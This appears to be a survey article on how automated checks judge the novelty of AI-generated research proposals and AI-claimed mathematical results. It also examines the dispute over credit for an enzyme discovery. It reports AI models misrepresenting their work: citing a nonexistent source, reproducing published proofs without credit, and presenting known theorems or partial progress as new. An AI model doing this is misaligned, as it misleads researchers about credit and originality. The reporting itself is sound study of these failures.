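Liu and Zhai propose a way to test novelty scores without asking anyone how novel a paper is. They keep the paper the same, change the reference pool and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Under their axioms, the score should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content or contains later work, and rise when the pool becomes less relevant.

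Liu and Zhai applied the tests to 100 papers from each of ten research topics in language, vision and biomedical AI, but ran the AI Scientist check on only three topics because of its cost. The table shows how often four of the systems moved in the right direction. The first system measures the distance between a paper's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour in the pool. NovaScore splits a text into small claims and looks for each one in the pool.

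| Change to the pool | Nearest embedding | NovaScore | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a reworded copy | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of its claims, reworded, over other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Use papers from a distant field | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Use papers published later instead of the newest earlier ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

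RAG-Novelty, which matched the reviewers' ratings well, usually failed to respond even to an exact copy. Its score is a whole number from 1 to 10, and for more than half of the papers the score did not change, which counts as a failure. The simplest system did best on copies but did worse when the overlap was spread over several papers. No system reliably gave a lower score when the pool contained later papers, even though later work is the most likely to have incorporated a paper's contribution.

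The axioms avoid the need for unstable human scores, but they don't set the score below which a paper counts as old. They only require, for example, that the score fall when a quarter of the paper's claims appear elsewhere. One test requires a lower score when a single earlier paper contains all the claims than when several papers contain one each. This assumes that a new combination of old claims keeps some novelty, which is disputed. Liu and Zhai describe the axioms as necessary but not sufficient, so a system could pass every test and still judge novelty badly.

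Liu and Zhai also tested 197 real disputes in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper as grounds for doubting a submission's novelty. Adding that paper to the pool lowered the nearest-embedding score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score stayed the same because another paper in the pool was already closer. The named paper was typically the eighth closest. NovaScore changed in 94 cases, rising in 47 and falling in 47.

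## How automated novelty checks err

A system that generates ideas must pursue or drop each proposal, so it has to turn a novelty score into a decision. Liu and colleagues tested how well seven existing checks make that decision. Four are separate novelty checks within AI Scientist, CoI-Agent, AutoResearchClaw (ARC) and the system of Si and colleagues. The other three are ResearchAgent, AI Scientist-v2 and the feedback tool that Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues present in *ScholarEval* (2025). These three only rate or comment on ideas, so Liu and colleagues added rules that turn their output into a pass or a rejection.

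Liu's team also built its own check, ClaimNov. All the checks used the same short proposals and reference pools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the final judgment in every check except ARC, which only compares words.

### Four kinds of test proposal

To build a set of old ideas, Liu and colleagues took 100 papers that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had singled out in 2026. Sonnet 4.6 disguised each as a new proposal in four ways. The mildest disguise mostly changes "we did" to "we will", and a stronger one rewrites every sentence in different vocabulary. A third also changes the motivation and the order of the contributions and drops the method's name. The hardest starts from a different theory and leaves out all specific figures, so that a hurried reader would take the proposal for unrelated work. For the two harder disguises, the model also had to confirm that the core contribution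 was still the same. Each pool held the source paper and up to 19 closely related earlier papers. Dropping the five sources that had no such related papers left 380 disguised proposals.

To get new ideas, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on 30 papers from 2025. They used 400 that Claude Opus 4.6 judged to contain a contribution established by papers after March 2026 and no contribution established by earlier papers. They counted every rejection of these ideas as a false alarm.

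The remaining proposals are partly old. They are 160 rewritten ICLR submissions, each with a contribution that a reviewer had disputed, and the 100 hybrids, which add an earlier paper's core contribution to a later-published idea. A check should pass the hybrids and, ideally, name the earlier paper.

### The same proposal without its source

A check that rejects everything would catch every disguised paper, so Liu and colleagues ran each disguised proposal a second time with its source removed from the pool. Nothing else changes, so a check that responds to the source should now pass the proposal. If the check still rejects it, the rejection must have another cause, such as a familiar topic. There is good reason to treat the proposal as new relative to the remaining papers, because its source appeared after all of them and a leading conference singled it out.

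| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the source (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

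The check by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper but rejected almost as many proposals without the source. It named the correct source in 379 of the 380 cases, so it did identify the copies, but it also wrongly treats much weaker resemblances as matches.

AI Scientist named the source in only 292 of its 380 correct rejections, although it could list up to three papers. Its high false-alarm rate may come partly from a default setting that counts an idea as not novel if the model has not decided after ten rounds of searching.

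Some of the other results depend heavily on the rules Liu's team added. With a rule that passed only originality ratings of 4 or 5, ResearchAgent rejected a larger share of the later-published ideas than of the disguised papers. ScholarEval rejected nothing at the cutoff the team first chose. At the cutoff that worked best on the same data, it caught 359 disguised papers, but it also rejected 134 without the source and 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

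ARC caught most of the mildest disguises and none of the others, as one would expect of a program that looks for shared words.

Only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov caught nearly all the copies while raising few false alarms. CoI-Agent rejects an idea only if it is almost identical to an earlier paper. ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is not statistically reliable, because the 400 later-published ideas come from only 26 papers. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms and four of ClaimNov's six concern ideas based on the same paper.

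### Why one filter went from rejecting 1% to rejecting 96%

In 2024, Si and colleagues' novelty check and a feasibility filter together removed only about 1% of the finished proposals, but the same kind of check rejected nearly everything in the audit.

The number of comparisons cannot explain the change. One match is enough for a rejection, and the check examined ten papers per proposal in 2024 but only five in the audit. If the comparisons are independent, a rejection rate of 1% over ten comparisons means that about one comparison in 1,000 produced a match. A rate of 96% over five comparisons requires a match in 47% of them:

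1 − (1 − 0.47)⁵ ≈ 0.96

One likely cause is the change of judge from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6. In a side experiment by Liu and colleagues, the number of rejections varied widely between judges. The researchers gave three models the same question and the eight abstracts closest to each of 400 ideas that were later published. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rejected 25 of the ideas, Sonnet 4.6 rejected 47 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rejected 104. Rejections by Sonnet 4.6 also rose from 13 to 27 when the researchers sent it the same prompts for 150 ideas through Amazon instead of Anthropic.

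The pools of papers are another likely cause. In 2024 the check searched Semantic Scholar, and the invented terms in the proposals may have led it to loosely related papers. In the audit, every paper in the pool was closely related. For the later-published ideas, the pool held papers that cited the paper behind the idea or appeared in its reference list. The five closest of these will usually address a similar problem, and a strict judge may count that as a match. The audit's proposals were also shorter, at 150 to 400 words instead of almost 1,200 in 2024, so they had fewer details to distinguish them.

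Nobody has run the old judge on the new pools or the new judge on the 2024 proposals, so we don't know how much each cause contributes. Either way, a rejection rate measured with one judge and one collection of papers is a poor guide to how the same check would perform with another judge or collection.

### How ClaimNov reaches a verdict

ClaimNov checks novelty claim by claim. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first extracts one to four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a result or a resource such as a dataset. It does the same with the abstract of every paper in the pool.

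For each claim in the proposal, the program uses embeddings to find the closest claims of the same type, taking no more than one from any paper. It retrieves ten in a small pool and up to 40 in a large one. GPT-4o-mini then grades how far each earlier claim covers the new one:

| Grade | Meaning | Value in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Same topic only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Partial coverage, with important differences | 0.5 |
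| 4 | Strong coverage, with minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | Full coverage | 1 |

The program sorts the values from highest to lowest and averages them, giving each value half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.25e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

Suppose a claim has only three matches, graded 4, 3 and 2. Its coverage is (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / 1.75, or 0.61. Its novelty is one minus the coverage, or 0.39.

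The score for the whole proposal is a weighted average of the claims' novelty. Problems have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1. One of the hardest disguises in the test comes from a paper on limiting how far each training step can change a model's behaviour. ClaimNov found two method claims with a novelty of 0.39 each, a result with 0.38, and a plan to test the method on both language tasks and robots, which it labelled as a problem and scored 0.75. The proposal's score is therefore:

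(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.52

This score seems high for a copy. One reason is that the least important claim received the largest weight. Another is that the formula averages over papers, although a single earlier paper is enough to make a claim old. If one paper covers a claim completely and the nine other matches are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5.

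The verdict comes from Sonnet 4.6, not from the score. Sonnet reads the claims, their closest matches with the grades, and up to eight abstracts, then looks for one paper with the same core problem and approach. In the example, it rejected the proposal and named the right source, and it passed the proposal once the source was gone.

Liu and colleagues tried to base the verdict on the score alone but found no cutoff that worked well in general. They tested the scoring on claims whose novelty ICLR reviewers had praised or disputed. The scoring ranked a praised claim above a disputed one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain comparison of embeddings reached 61%.

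The list of claims and grades makes the judge more cautious. With the list, Sonnet 4.6 caught 367 disguised papers, compared with 373 when it read only the eight closest abstracts. But it also rejected only 18 proposals without their source instead of 57, and its false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 11.8%. The list reduced gpt-oss-120b's catches more, from 319 to 287 out of 347, while cutting its false alarms from 25 to one. gpt-oss-120b did slightly better without the list on the score that subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of old ideas caught.

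### Copies are easier to catch than ordinary overlap

ClaimNov's 97% catch rate was measured on small, ready-made pools of papers, which hardly test its search. When the researchers enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 proposals with the hardest disguise, down from 35.

The disguised papers are also an unusual kind of old idea, because one earlier abstract contains everything important in the proposal. A more typical AI proposal that overlaps with earlier work may share the core of a paper but differ in many details. GPT-4o-mini would probably give such a match a 3, which ClaimNov's final judge can easily treat as related work. Sonnet 4.6 also both wrote and judged the disguises, and its own writing habits may have made them easier for it to judge.

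Annotators checked 45 later-published ideas by hand, confirming 28 as new and judging the other 17 already done. ClaimNov had rejected two of the 28 and none of the 17, which suggests that the problem is serious.

| Check | Confirmed as new, rejected (of 28) | Already done, rejected (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist | 11 | 11 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 14 | 10 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |
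| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

The sample is small, but the estimate for all 400 ideas supports the same conclusion. If people would confirm only about 60% of the ideas as new, about 160 are old. ClaimNov rejected six of the 400, so it caught at most about 4% of the old ones. CoI-Agent rejected 15, so it caught at most about 9%. Even if only 80 ideas are old, ClaimNov caught at most 8% of them.

These old ideas were probably harder than average, since Opus 4.6 had missed the overlap when it selected them. Liu and colleagues also examined 407 generated ideas for which Opus had found a single earlier paper that did the same thing. ClaimNov rejected 18% of these, while Sonnet 4.6 rejected 55% when it read only the closest abstracts. That comparison favours Sonnet's simpler check, because Opus had found the matches by reading the same abstracts.

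Annotators checked 15 of these ideas and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten matches per claim rejected one of the nine. The judge with only the abstracts rejected seven of the nine, but also three of the six ideas the annotators considered new. The catch rate on disguised papers is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary duplicates ClaimNov would find.

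The difference is large for a system that has to choose among many ideas. Suppose 40 of its 200 proposals are old. With the rates from the disguised papers, ClaimNov rejects 39 of the old ideas and about two of the new ones, so less than 1% of the proposals that pass are old. If ClaimNov catches only a fifth of the old ideas, 32 of them pass along with 158 new ones. About 17% of the proposals that pass are old, compared with 20% before the check.

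If its rates from the audit applied here, the check by Si and colleagues would reject all 40 old ideas and about 154 of the 160 new ones, leaving about six proposals. A group that can run only six projects might accept this, but those six may not be the best. The check passes ideas that differ from even the closest existing papers, and in the study by Zhong and colleagues, the proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst ratings.

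### Proposals that are partly old

The strict checks did even worse on proposals with one old contribution. The table shows their results on the hybrids and on the papers that ICLR accepted despite a dispute.

| Check | Accepted papers rejected | Hybrids passed (of 100) | Hybrids passed with the earlier paper named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| AI Scientist | 53% | 18 | 0 |
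| CoI-Agent | 10% | 76 | 0 |
| ClaimNov | 3% | 91 | 18 |

AI Scientist rejected 53% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 40% of those that ICLR had turned down. Its verdicts evidently had little to do with whether the overlap mattered to the conference.

The existing checks name an earlier paper only when they reject a proposal, so the author of a partly old proposal either has it rejected or gets no warning. ClaimNov can pass a proposal and still point out which claim is old, but it often pointed to the wrong paper. In the ICLR disputes, its top-ranked paper was the one the reviewer had named in 21% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to the whole proposal. Sometimes ClaimNov had not extracted the disputed contribution. When the dispute concerned a dataset or another resource, it extracted a claim of that type in only 12 of 39 cases.

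For the hybrids, a keyword search with BM25 ranked the right paper first in 74 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for ClaimNov. The hybrids state the added contribution explicitly, which helps a keyword search. A practical tool could use ClaimNov for the verdict and an ordinary search for the list of papers. With BM25 as the search, this combination both passed the hybrid and named the right paper in 67 cases.

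### Verdicts that change with the wording

Changing only the prompt can produce very different verdicts from the same model on the same ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers took highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had praised for originality and paired each with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt, given only the research area. They assumed that the published idea was always more novel. A professor who checked 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed every time, including on the 25 that the best model had got wrong.

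OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and was asked which was which. When the prompt left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel, the model's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. These reversals show error whichever idea is better, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

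There is also no obvious best prompt. When the models judged ideas one at a time, removing a warning against trivial contributions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. A prompt that works well with one model may need retesting whenever the model changes.

Access to earlier papers helped the models less than one might expect and sometimes misled them. In one case, a model had correctly called an idea novel for combining two concepts. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, a model treated a small sample of the literature as if it were complete. It first identified an idea as a collection of known components, then called it novel because none of the five abstracts it received contained the whole combination.

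The same researchers tested the Idea Novelty Checker and the agent from AI Scientist, which both search the literature. Both scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest prompt without a search, whichever of two models was the judge. However, the test asked whether an idea was novel enough for a leading conference, so an obvious combination counted as not novel even if nobody had published it. A check that looks for an earlier paper with the same idea could correctly find none and still be marked wrong.

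More reasoning doesn't reliably fix these errors either. Schopf and Färber found that models trained to reason before answering consistently judged novelty better than others, but in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* a lower reasoning setting reduced performance by at most seven points and sometimes improved it. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) builds on the finding that a model's verdict often doesn't follow from its own reasoning. Its method estimates the model's novelty judgment from its internal activity, then gives the model that estimate before it answers. This improved novelty judgments by 22.3% on average over strong alternatives. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

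### Tools that report instead of deciding

Some tools collect evidence and leave the verdict to a person. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for conference reviewers. A model identifies a paper's main task and up to three contributions, and searches for each in three wordings. For one example paper, the searches returned 2,328 results, which the program narrowed to 73. The model then compares the contributions with the full text of the closest papers.

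To mark a claim of novelty as refuted by an earlier paper, the model must quote a passage from each of the two papers. If a program can't find both quotations in the papers, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute". Zhang and colleagues accept that this causes more misses, because they think a false accusation harms authors more than an overlooked overlap does. That makes sense in peer review, but someone about to spend months on a proposal may prefer a few false alarms to a miss. The tool also ignores diagrams and can't compare formulas reliably, so it could overlook a mathematical result written in different notation.

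Zhang and colleagues have published OpenNovelty reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions. A preliminary analysis suggests that the tool can find closely related papers that the authors overlooked, but the team lists a comparison with reviewers and experts as future work, so it is not yet known how often OpenNovelty is wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested a simplified imitation that compares contributions only with abstracts and does not check quotations. When it rejected a proposal only if all its contributions were old, it caught 379 of the 380 disguised papers, with a false-alarm rate of 11.5%. When one old contribution was enough for rejection, the false-alarm rate rose to 55.8%. Under the first rule, it passed 83 of the 100 hybrids and named the added paper in 64 of those 83, far more often than ClaimNov did on its own.

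ScholarEval gives researchers feedback on an idea before they carry it out. It lists the contributions the idea might make, such as a new method or a new kind of evaluation, and searches for papers on each. It follows the references of the most relevant papers, compares the idea with the abstracts it finds, and writes up strengths, weaknesses and suggestions. A separate part looks for evidence that the proposed methods will work.

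Moussa and colleagues tested this feedback on 117 ideas from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. An automated scorer rated from 1 to 5 how well the feedback covered each of 1,076 points that reviewers had made about the ideas. The best version of ScholarEval averaged 2.77, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a general tool that searches the web and writes reports. In a blind study, 18 experts submitted their own ideas and completed 46 evaluations. They rated ScholarEval's feedback as more useful, with an average of 7.8 compared with 6.6. However, a tool can cover most of what reviewers said and still miss the one paper that shows an idea isn't new. All the ideas were written by people, because expert reviews of AI ideas would have cost too much.

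*MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) describes a tool that writes novelty reports on finished papers. It collects the works a paper cites and the works those cite, and splits the paper into separate points to compare with them. It also draws on about 32,000 contributions from ICLR papers accepted between 2017 and 2025, with comments from their reviewers. A separate component then checks the report against the papers that the report cites.

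The researchers had a language model answer 118 yes-or-no questions about the quality of each report, such as whether it was complete and faithful to its sources. On 50 ICLR 2025 submissions, the tool scored 9.30 out of 10, compared with 8.18 for Deep Research with GPT-5. People who graded reports on 32 of the submissions also rated the tool's higher, at 4.48 out of 5 compared with 3.75. In a third test, GPT-5.4 compared the reports with the original reviewers' comments on novelty, and the tool again came first.

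That third test is fair only if the tool's collection excluded the test papers, because the collection includes reviewers' comments on accepted papers from the same conference. The quality scores also held up on 50 papers from other conferences and journals, which avoid this problem. But none of these tests measured how often the reports led a reader to the wrong verdict. The tool would have particular trouble with AI proposals because it starts from a paper's own references, and a proposal that reuses a method without citing its source gives the tool little to follow.

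## Novelty checks on open mathematical problems and an enzyme claim

A mathematical result is easier to compare with earlier work than a research proposal is, because its contribution is already known: it is a precise statement with a finished proof. An earlier theorem anticipates the statement if it implies it, and a mathematician can settle that by writing out the deduction. Finding the earlier theorem, however, is no easier than finding an earlier method in machine learning. Checking a proposal can save months of work on an old idea, but for a mathematical result the work is already done, and the check determines whether the result can be called a discovery.

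### Problems listed as open

Many recent cases concern questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects these on a website that marks each one as open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), so a problem marked open may already have been solved. For example, a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved problem 490.

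Two of the paper's 14 authors, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, had GPT-5 search for a solution to every problem then listed as open. They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search even though the problem was labeled open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, but anyone can check the references. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

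Some of the solutions were hard to find. The answer to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in a 1959 paper in German. Problem 515 is about an integral, and its answer follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper. The theorem doesn't mention Erdős or his question, and someone still had to confirm that it applied, because it concerns "subharmonic" functions and covers the problem only if the paper's definition of them allows a certain kind of singularity. GPT-5 helped by pointing out the relevant passages.

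The ten successes don't show how many solutions the search missed, but it apparently missed at least one. In January 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, proved several Erdős problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them, problem 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 397 was not among the ten whose solutions GPT-5 had found two months earlier. A search that covers only research papers can easily miss an exam question.

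Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others have begun to post failed literature searches on the website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the search and on how likely an earlier solution was to begin with.

A larger study suggests that the likelihood that a problem labelled open already has a solution varies a great deal. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study screened 700 Erdős problems labelled open and addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions seem to be new, while the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. Those eight are about 1% of the problems screened but 62% of those addressed. The problems that AI can settle are probably among the easier ones, which someone is more likely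 to have solved before.

Suppose that a search finds 80% of all earlier solutions. If 5% of the problems on a list have one, a failed search leaves a chance of about 1% that a given problem is already solved:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

If 60% have one, the chance after a failed search is still about 23%. The right starting figure for problems that a model has just solved is unknown, and 13 cases are too few to estimate it well. But a failed search should reassure people less when AI has just solved the problem than when every attempt to solve it has failed.

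### Problem 728 and the distance from earlier work

The best-documented search concerns problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Sothanaphan describes how the claim developed. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro and written the proof for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. But the website's wording was vague, and participants in its forum decided that the proof settled only part of what Erdős had meant. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended its argument, and Aristotle had a proof of the full version by 6 January. Nobody could look for an earlier answer until the forum had agreed on the question.

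A forum volunteer known as KoishiChan then searched the literature and found no earlier solution. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, so this failed search is stronger evidence of novelty than one by someone without that record.

The forum also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published related theorems in 2015. He replied on 11 January that modifying his old argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. The version he then wrote up was at first slightly stronger than the corresponding result from the AI argument. His 2015 theorem had kept one quantity fixed, while the new results let it grow.

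As far as anyone knows, no earlier paper contained or directly implied the answer, so the statement counts as new. The method was much less new, since the mathematician who wrote the closest earlier paper could reach a similar result within days. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods. A specialist can often judge how far a result goes beyond earlier work, which a search for the statement cannot measure.

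### Hundreds of questions in Banach space theory

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that gives a rough idea of how often published questions already have answers. It was applied to the theory of Banach spaces, a branch of mathematical analysis. A program scanned research papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know" and queued 1,433 papers. AI agents then read the passages, looked for existing answers and tried to settle the remaining questions. All the results came from OpenAI models that predate GPT-5.6.

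| How the pipeline classified the question | Records | Source papers |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution claimed | 126 | 124 |
| Counterexample claimed | 102 | 101 |
| Another paper explicitly answers it | 140 | 137 |
| A known theorem implies the answer | 116 | 114 |

The right-hand column counts the papers in which the questions appeared, not the answers anyone has confirmed. Its numbers are slightly lower because one paper can pose several questions. In the last row, the agent had to reformulate the question or make some other connection before the known theorem answered it.

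The two bottom rows together contain 256 records, compared with 228 claimed solutions and counterexamples, so slightly more than half of the apparent answers came from the literature. This supports the impression from the Erdős problems that many questions that look open have already been answered. The true share could be higher, because the agents may have missed earlier answers and some of the 228 claims will turn out to be wrong. It could be lower if some of the supposed literature answers don't fit the question.

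People had reviewed another 41 results, which the table excludes. They verified 31 and rejected ten. That 76% success rate may not apply to the remaining claims, because Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva selected the results they considered worth checking.

They warn that even a correct proof may not be new. The agents made targeted searches, particularly before classifying something as a full solution, but not exhaustive ones, so every claim of novelty is provisional until researchers who know the area have looked at it. In some cases, an agent found a theorem in the literature and at first wrote as if it had proved something new.

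### New problems with old proofs

Models can also repeat a published proof without citing it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan encountered this with a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. They wanted to know how many checks a code needs to exclude every pattern that represents a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. For a network of n points, a simple argument shows that about n checks are enough.

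GPT-5 first responded that about n checks were also necessary, and cited a nonexistent online answer. After the two researchers challenged this, it gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The researchers then found a construction showing that this number is also sufficient, and believed they had solved the problem.

Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, and GPT-5's part of the proof was identical to his. Bubeck and colleagues, who include the episode as a cautionary tale, think that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. After the researchers learned of Alon's paper, someone asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation. It gave the correct answer and named the paper and the theorem.

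In the later conversation, the user asked the Pro version what was known about the problem, whereas in the original the user asked the model to solve it. One success doesn't show which difference mattered, but it shows that a model can fail to credit a source that a closely related model can find. A separate search in a new conversation is therefore worthwhile even when the model that wrote the proof mentioned no earlier work.

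Another case looks more like rediscovery than copying. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function in small steps. That version proved a certain regularity for steps of up to 1/L, where L depends on how quickly the function's slope can change. GPT-5 Pro extended the range to 1.5/L. By then, a second version had reached 1.75/L, but it was too recent to be in the model's training data.

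Bubeck checked that GPT-5 Pro had not searched the web, and the model's proof differed from the published one, so it probably worked out the improvement itself. The result was still not new, because the published guarantee for step sizes up to 1.75/L already covers those up to 1.5/L.

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research questions that mathematicians have answered but not yet put online. Its second batch contained ten questions, which four systems attempted without further help. According to the project's report, as summarised in *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026), the systems did better when a question was structured like a published result. In several cases, they adapted the published proof line by line, including its terminology and notation, without citing it, which a human reviewer would have flagged as plagiarism.

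A search for the theorem's statement would miss this kind of reuse, because the statement is absent from the literature. The check also has to include a search for the argument used in the proof. That search should be easier than for the machine-learning proposals with invented names, because the terminology is preserved.

Access to the web makes it even harder to tell discovery from retrieval. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. The most any agent solved was seven without web access and 27 with it. When agents with web access solved a problem, they had nearly always fetched the published solution first. A correct proof from a system with web access is therefore weak evidence of an original idea unless someone checks what the system read.

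Yao and colleagues also had to correct their own collection. They included a solved problem only if they had found no solution from before 2026, but a second review of an early version revealed a problem whose answer was already in the literature.

### An attempt to check novelty with Lean

Volunteers who check one result at a time may not be able to keep up with the number of claims. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as part of a proof. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems. A language model classified 510 of these as fully resolved, about three a day, based on what the papers' authors wrote. Nobody independently checked whether the solutions were correct.

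Lean can check whether such solutions are correct, but not whether they are new. A theorem's absence from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, doesn't show that it is new. Porto explains that much published mathematics is missing because nobody has translated it into Lean, and that a trivial statement can be missing because nobody saw a reason to add it. One of Porto's test statements, that the sum of four even numbers is even, needs no new idea, and one of Lean's automatic procedures can prove it.

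Porto's system, AViD Journal, is meant to avoid both errors. A language model translates a paper's theorem into Lean, and the system runs six automatic proof procedures on it. If one succeeds, the system labels the theorem trivial. Otherwise it searches Mathlib and then two collections of ordinary mathematical statements. One has 9.2 million statements, mainly from arXiv, and the other has 8.07 million from journals and textbooks, with articles dating back to 1826. A language model judges whether any earlier statement is equivalent to the theorem, more general than it, or more specific.

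To test the system, Porto collected 26 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because the results were already known. He examined five in depth, along with five similar papers that had not been withdrawn. The system produced a faithful translation for four of the withdrawn papers but did not find the duplicated result for any of them.

The searches failed because the collections did not contain the earlier works. For 12 of the 26 withdrawn papers, the authors had named the work that anticipated theirs. Porto searched both collections for these 12 works by name and found none. Most dated from before 1991, when arXiv began.

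Twelve works are a small sample, and the results repeated in withdrawn papers may be older than those repeated in AI proofs. Porto expects better coverage when several groups build on a recent discovery, because their papers go online immediately. But the system dates arXiv papers only by month, so it cannot determine which of two papers posted a few days apart came first.

The translation into Lean also caused problems. In an early run, all five files were empty, and Lean accepted them because they contained no errors. A later file defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". Lean accepted that too, because it checks whether the formal text is consistent, not whether it matches the paper's meaning. All three translations of papers that had not been withdrawn were unfaithful, so the test does not measure how often the system raises false alarms.

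Two mistakes in the search would affect any similar tool. The system called a 2012 result old because it matched a 2018 paper, and it matched three of seven papers with themselves. Porto corrected both mistakes by excluding the paper being checked and any published after it.

### The enzyme system and unpublished findings

All these checks look for work that someone has made public. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

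Both accounts could be true. Claude may have helped with the discovery by adding something important to what the group already knew. It may instead have restated the group's findings, or reached the result without using them. How much credit Claude deserves depends on which of these happened, and a literature search is a poor way to find out.

If the group had not published the findings it shared, even a perfect search would have found nothing, and the enzyme system would count as new compared with the published literature although people already knew about it. First Proof creates this situation on purpose. Its authors know the answer to every question but keep the answers offline, so someone relying on a search would wrongly conclude that an AI system was the first to find them.

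Tracing the result's origin would require examining what Claude received. The record of the conversation that led to the result would show whether the findings were included there, but not whether Claude had learned them during training. Only the company could check the training data. Dated notes from the Copenhagen group could show what the group knew and when, but not whether Claude used it.

A smaller dispute of this kind arose over problem 728. For a time, forum participants believed that the final proof relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant that AI had not solved the problem on its own. Barreto explained that he had given the model no such observation, and Tao vouched for this account. KoishiChan's search of published work could not have settled the dispute, which was about what Barreto had typed into the model.

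Some researchers now document the source of a result as well as its proof. Acuaviva and Acuaviva published the original AI outputs for their main results and described what people had changed. Yao and colleagues exclude a problem from a model's test if an earlier model from the same line produced the solution, because the newer model may in effect have seen that solution. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording the model, its tools and every human intervention. Such a record would be more useful for the enzyme system than another literature search.

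## What a check costs per idea and how much AI tools save

Forum volunteers have checked many mathematical claims for free, but a group with a thousand research proposals has to spend money or working time to get them checked. Researchers have recorded several relevant times and prices, mostly for work that only resembles a novelty check.

### What the recorded figures paid for

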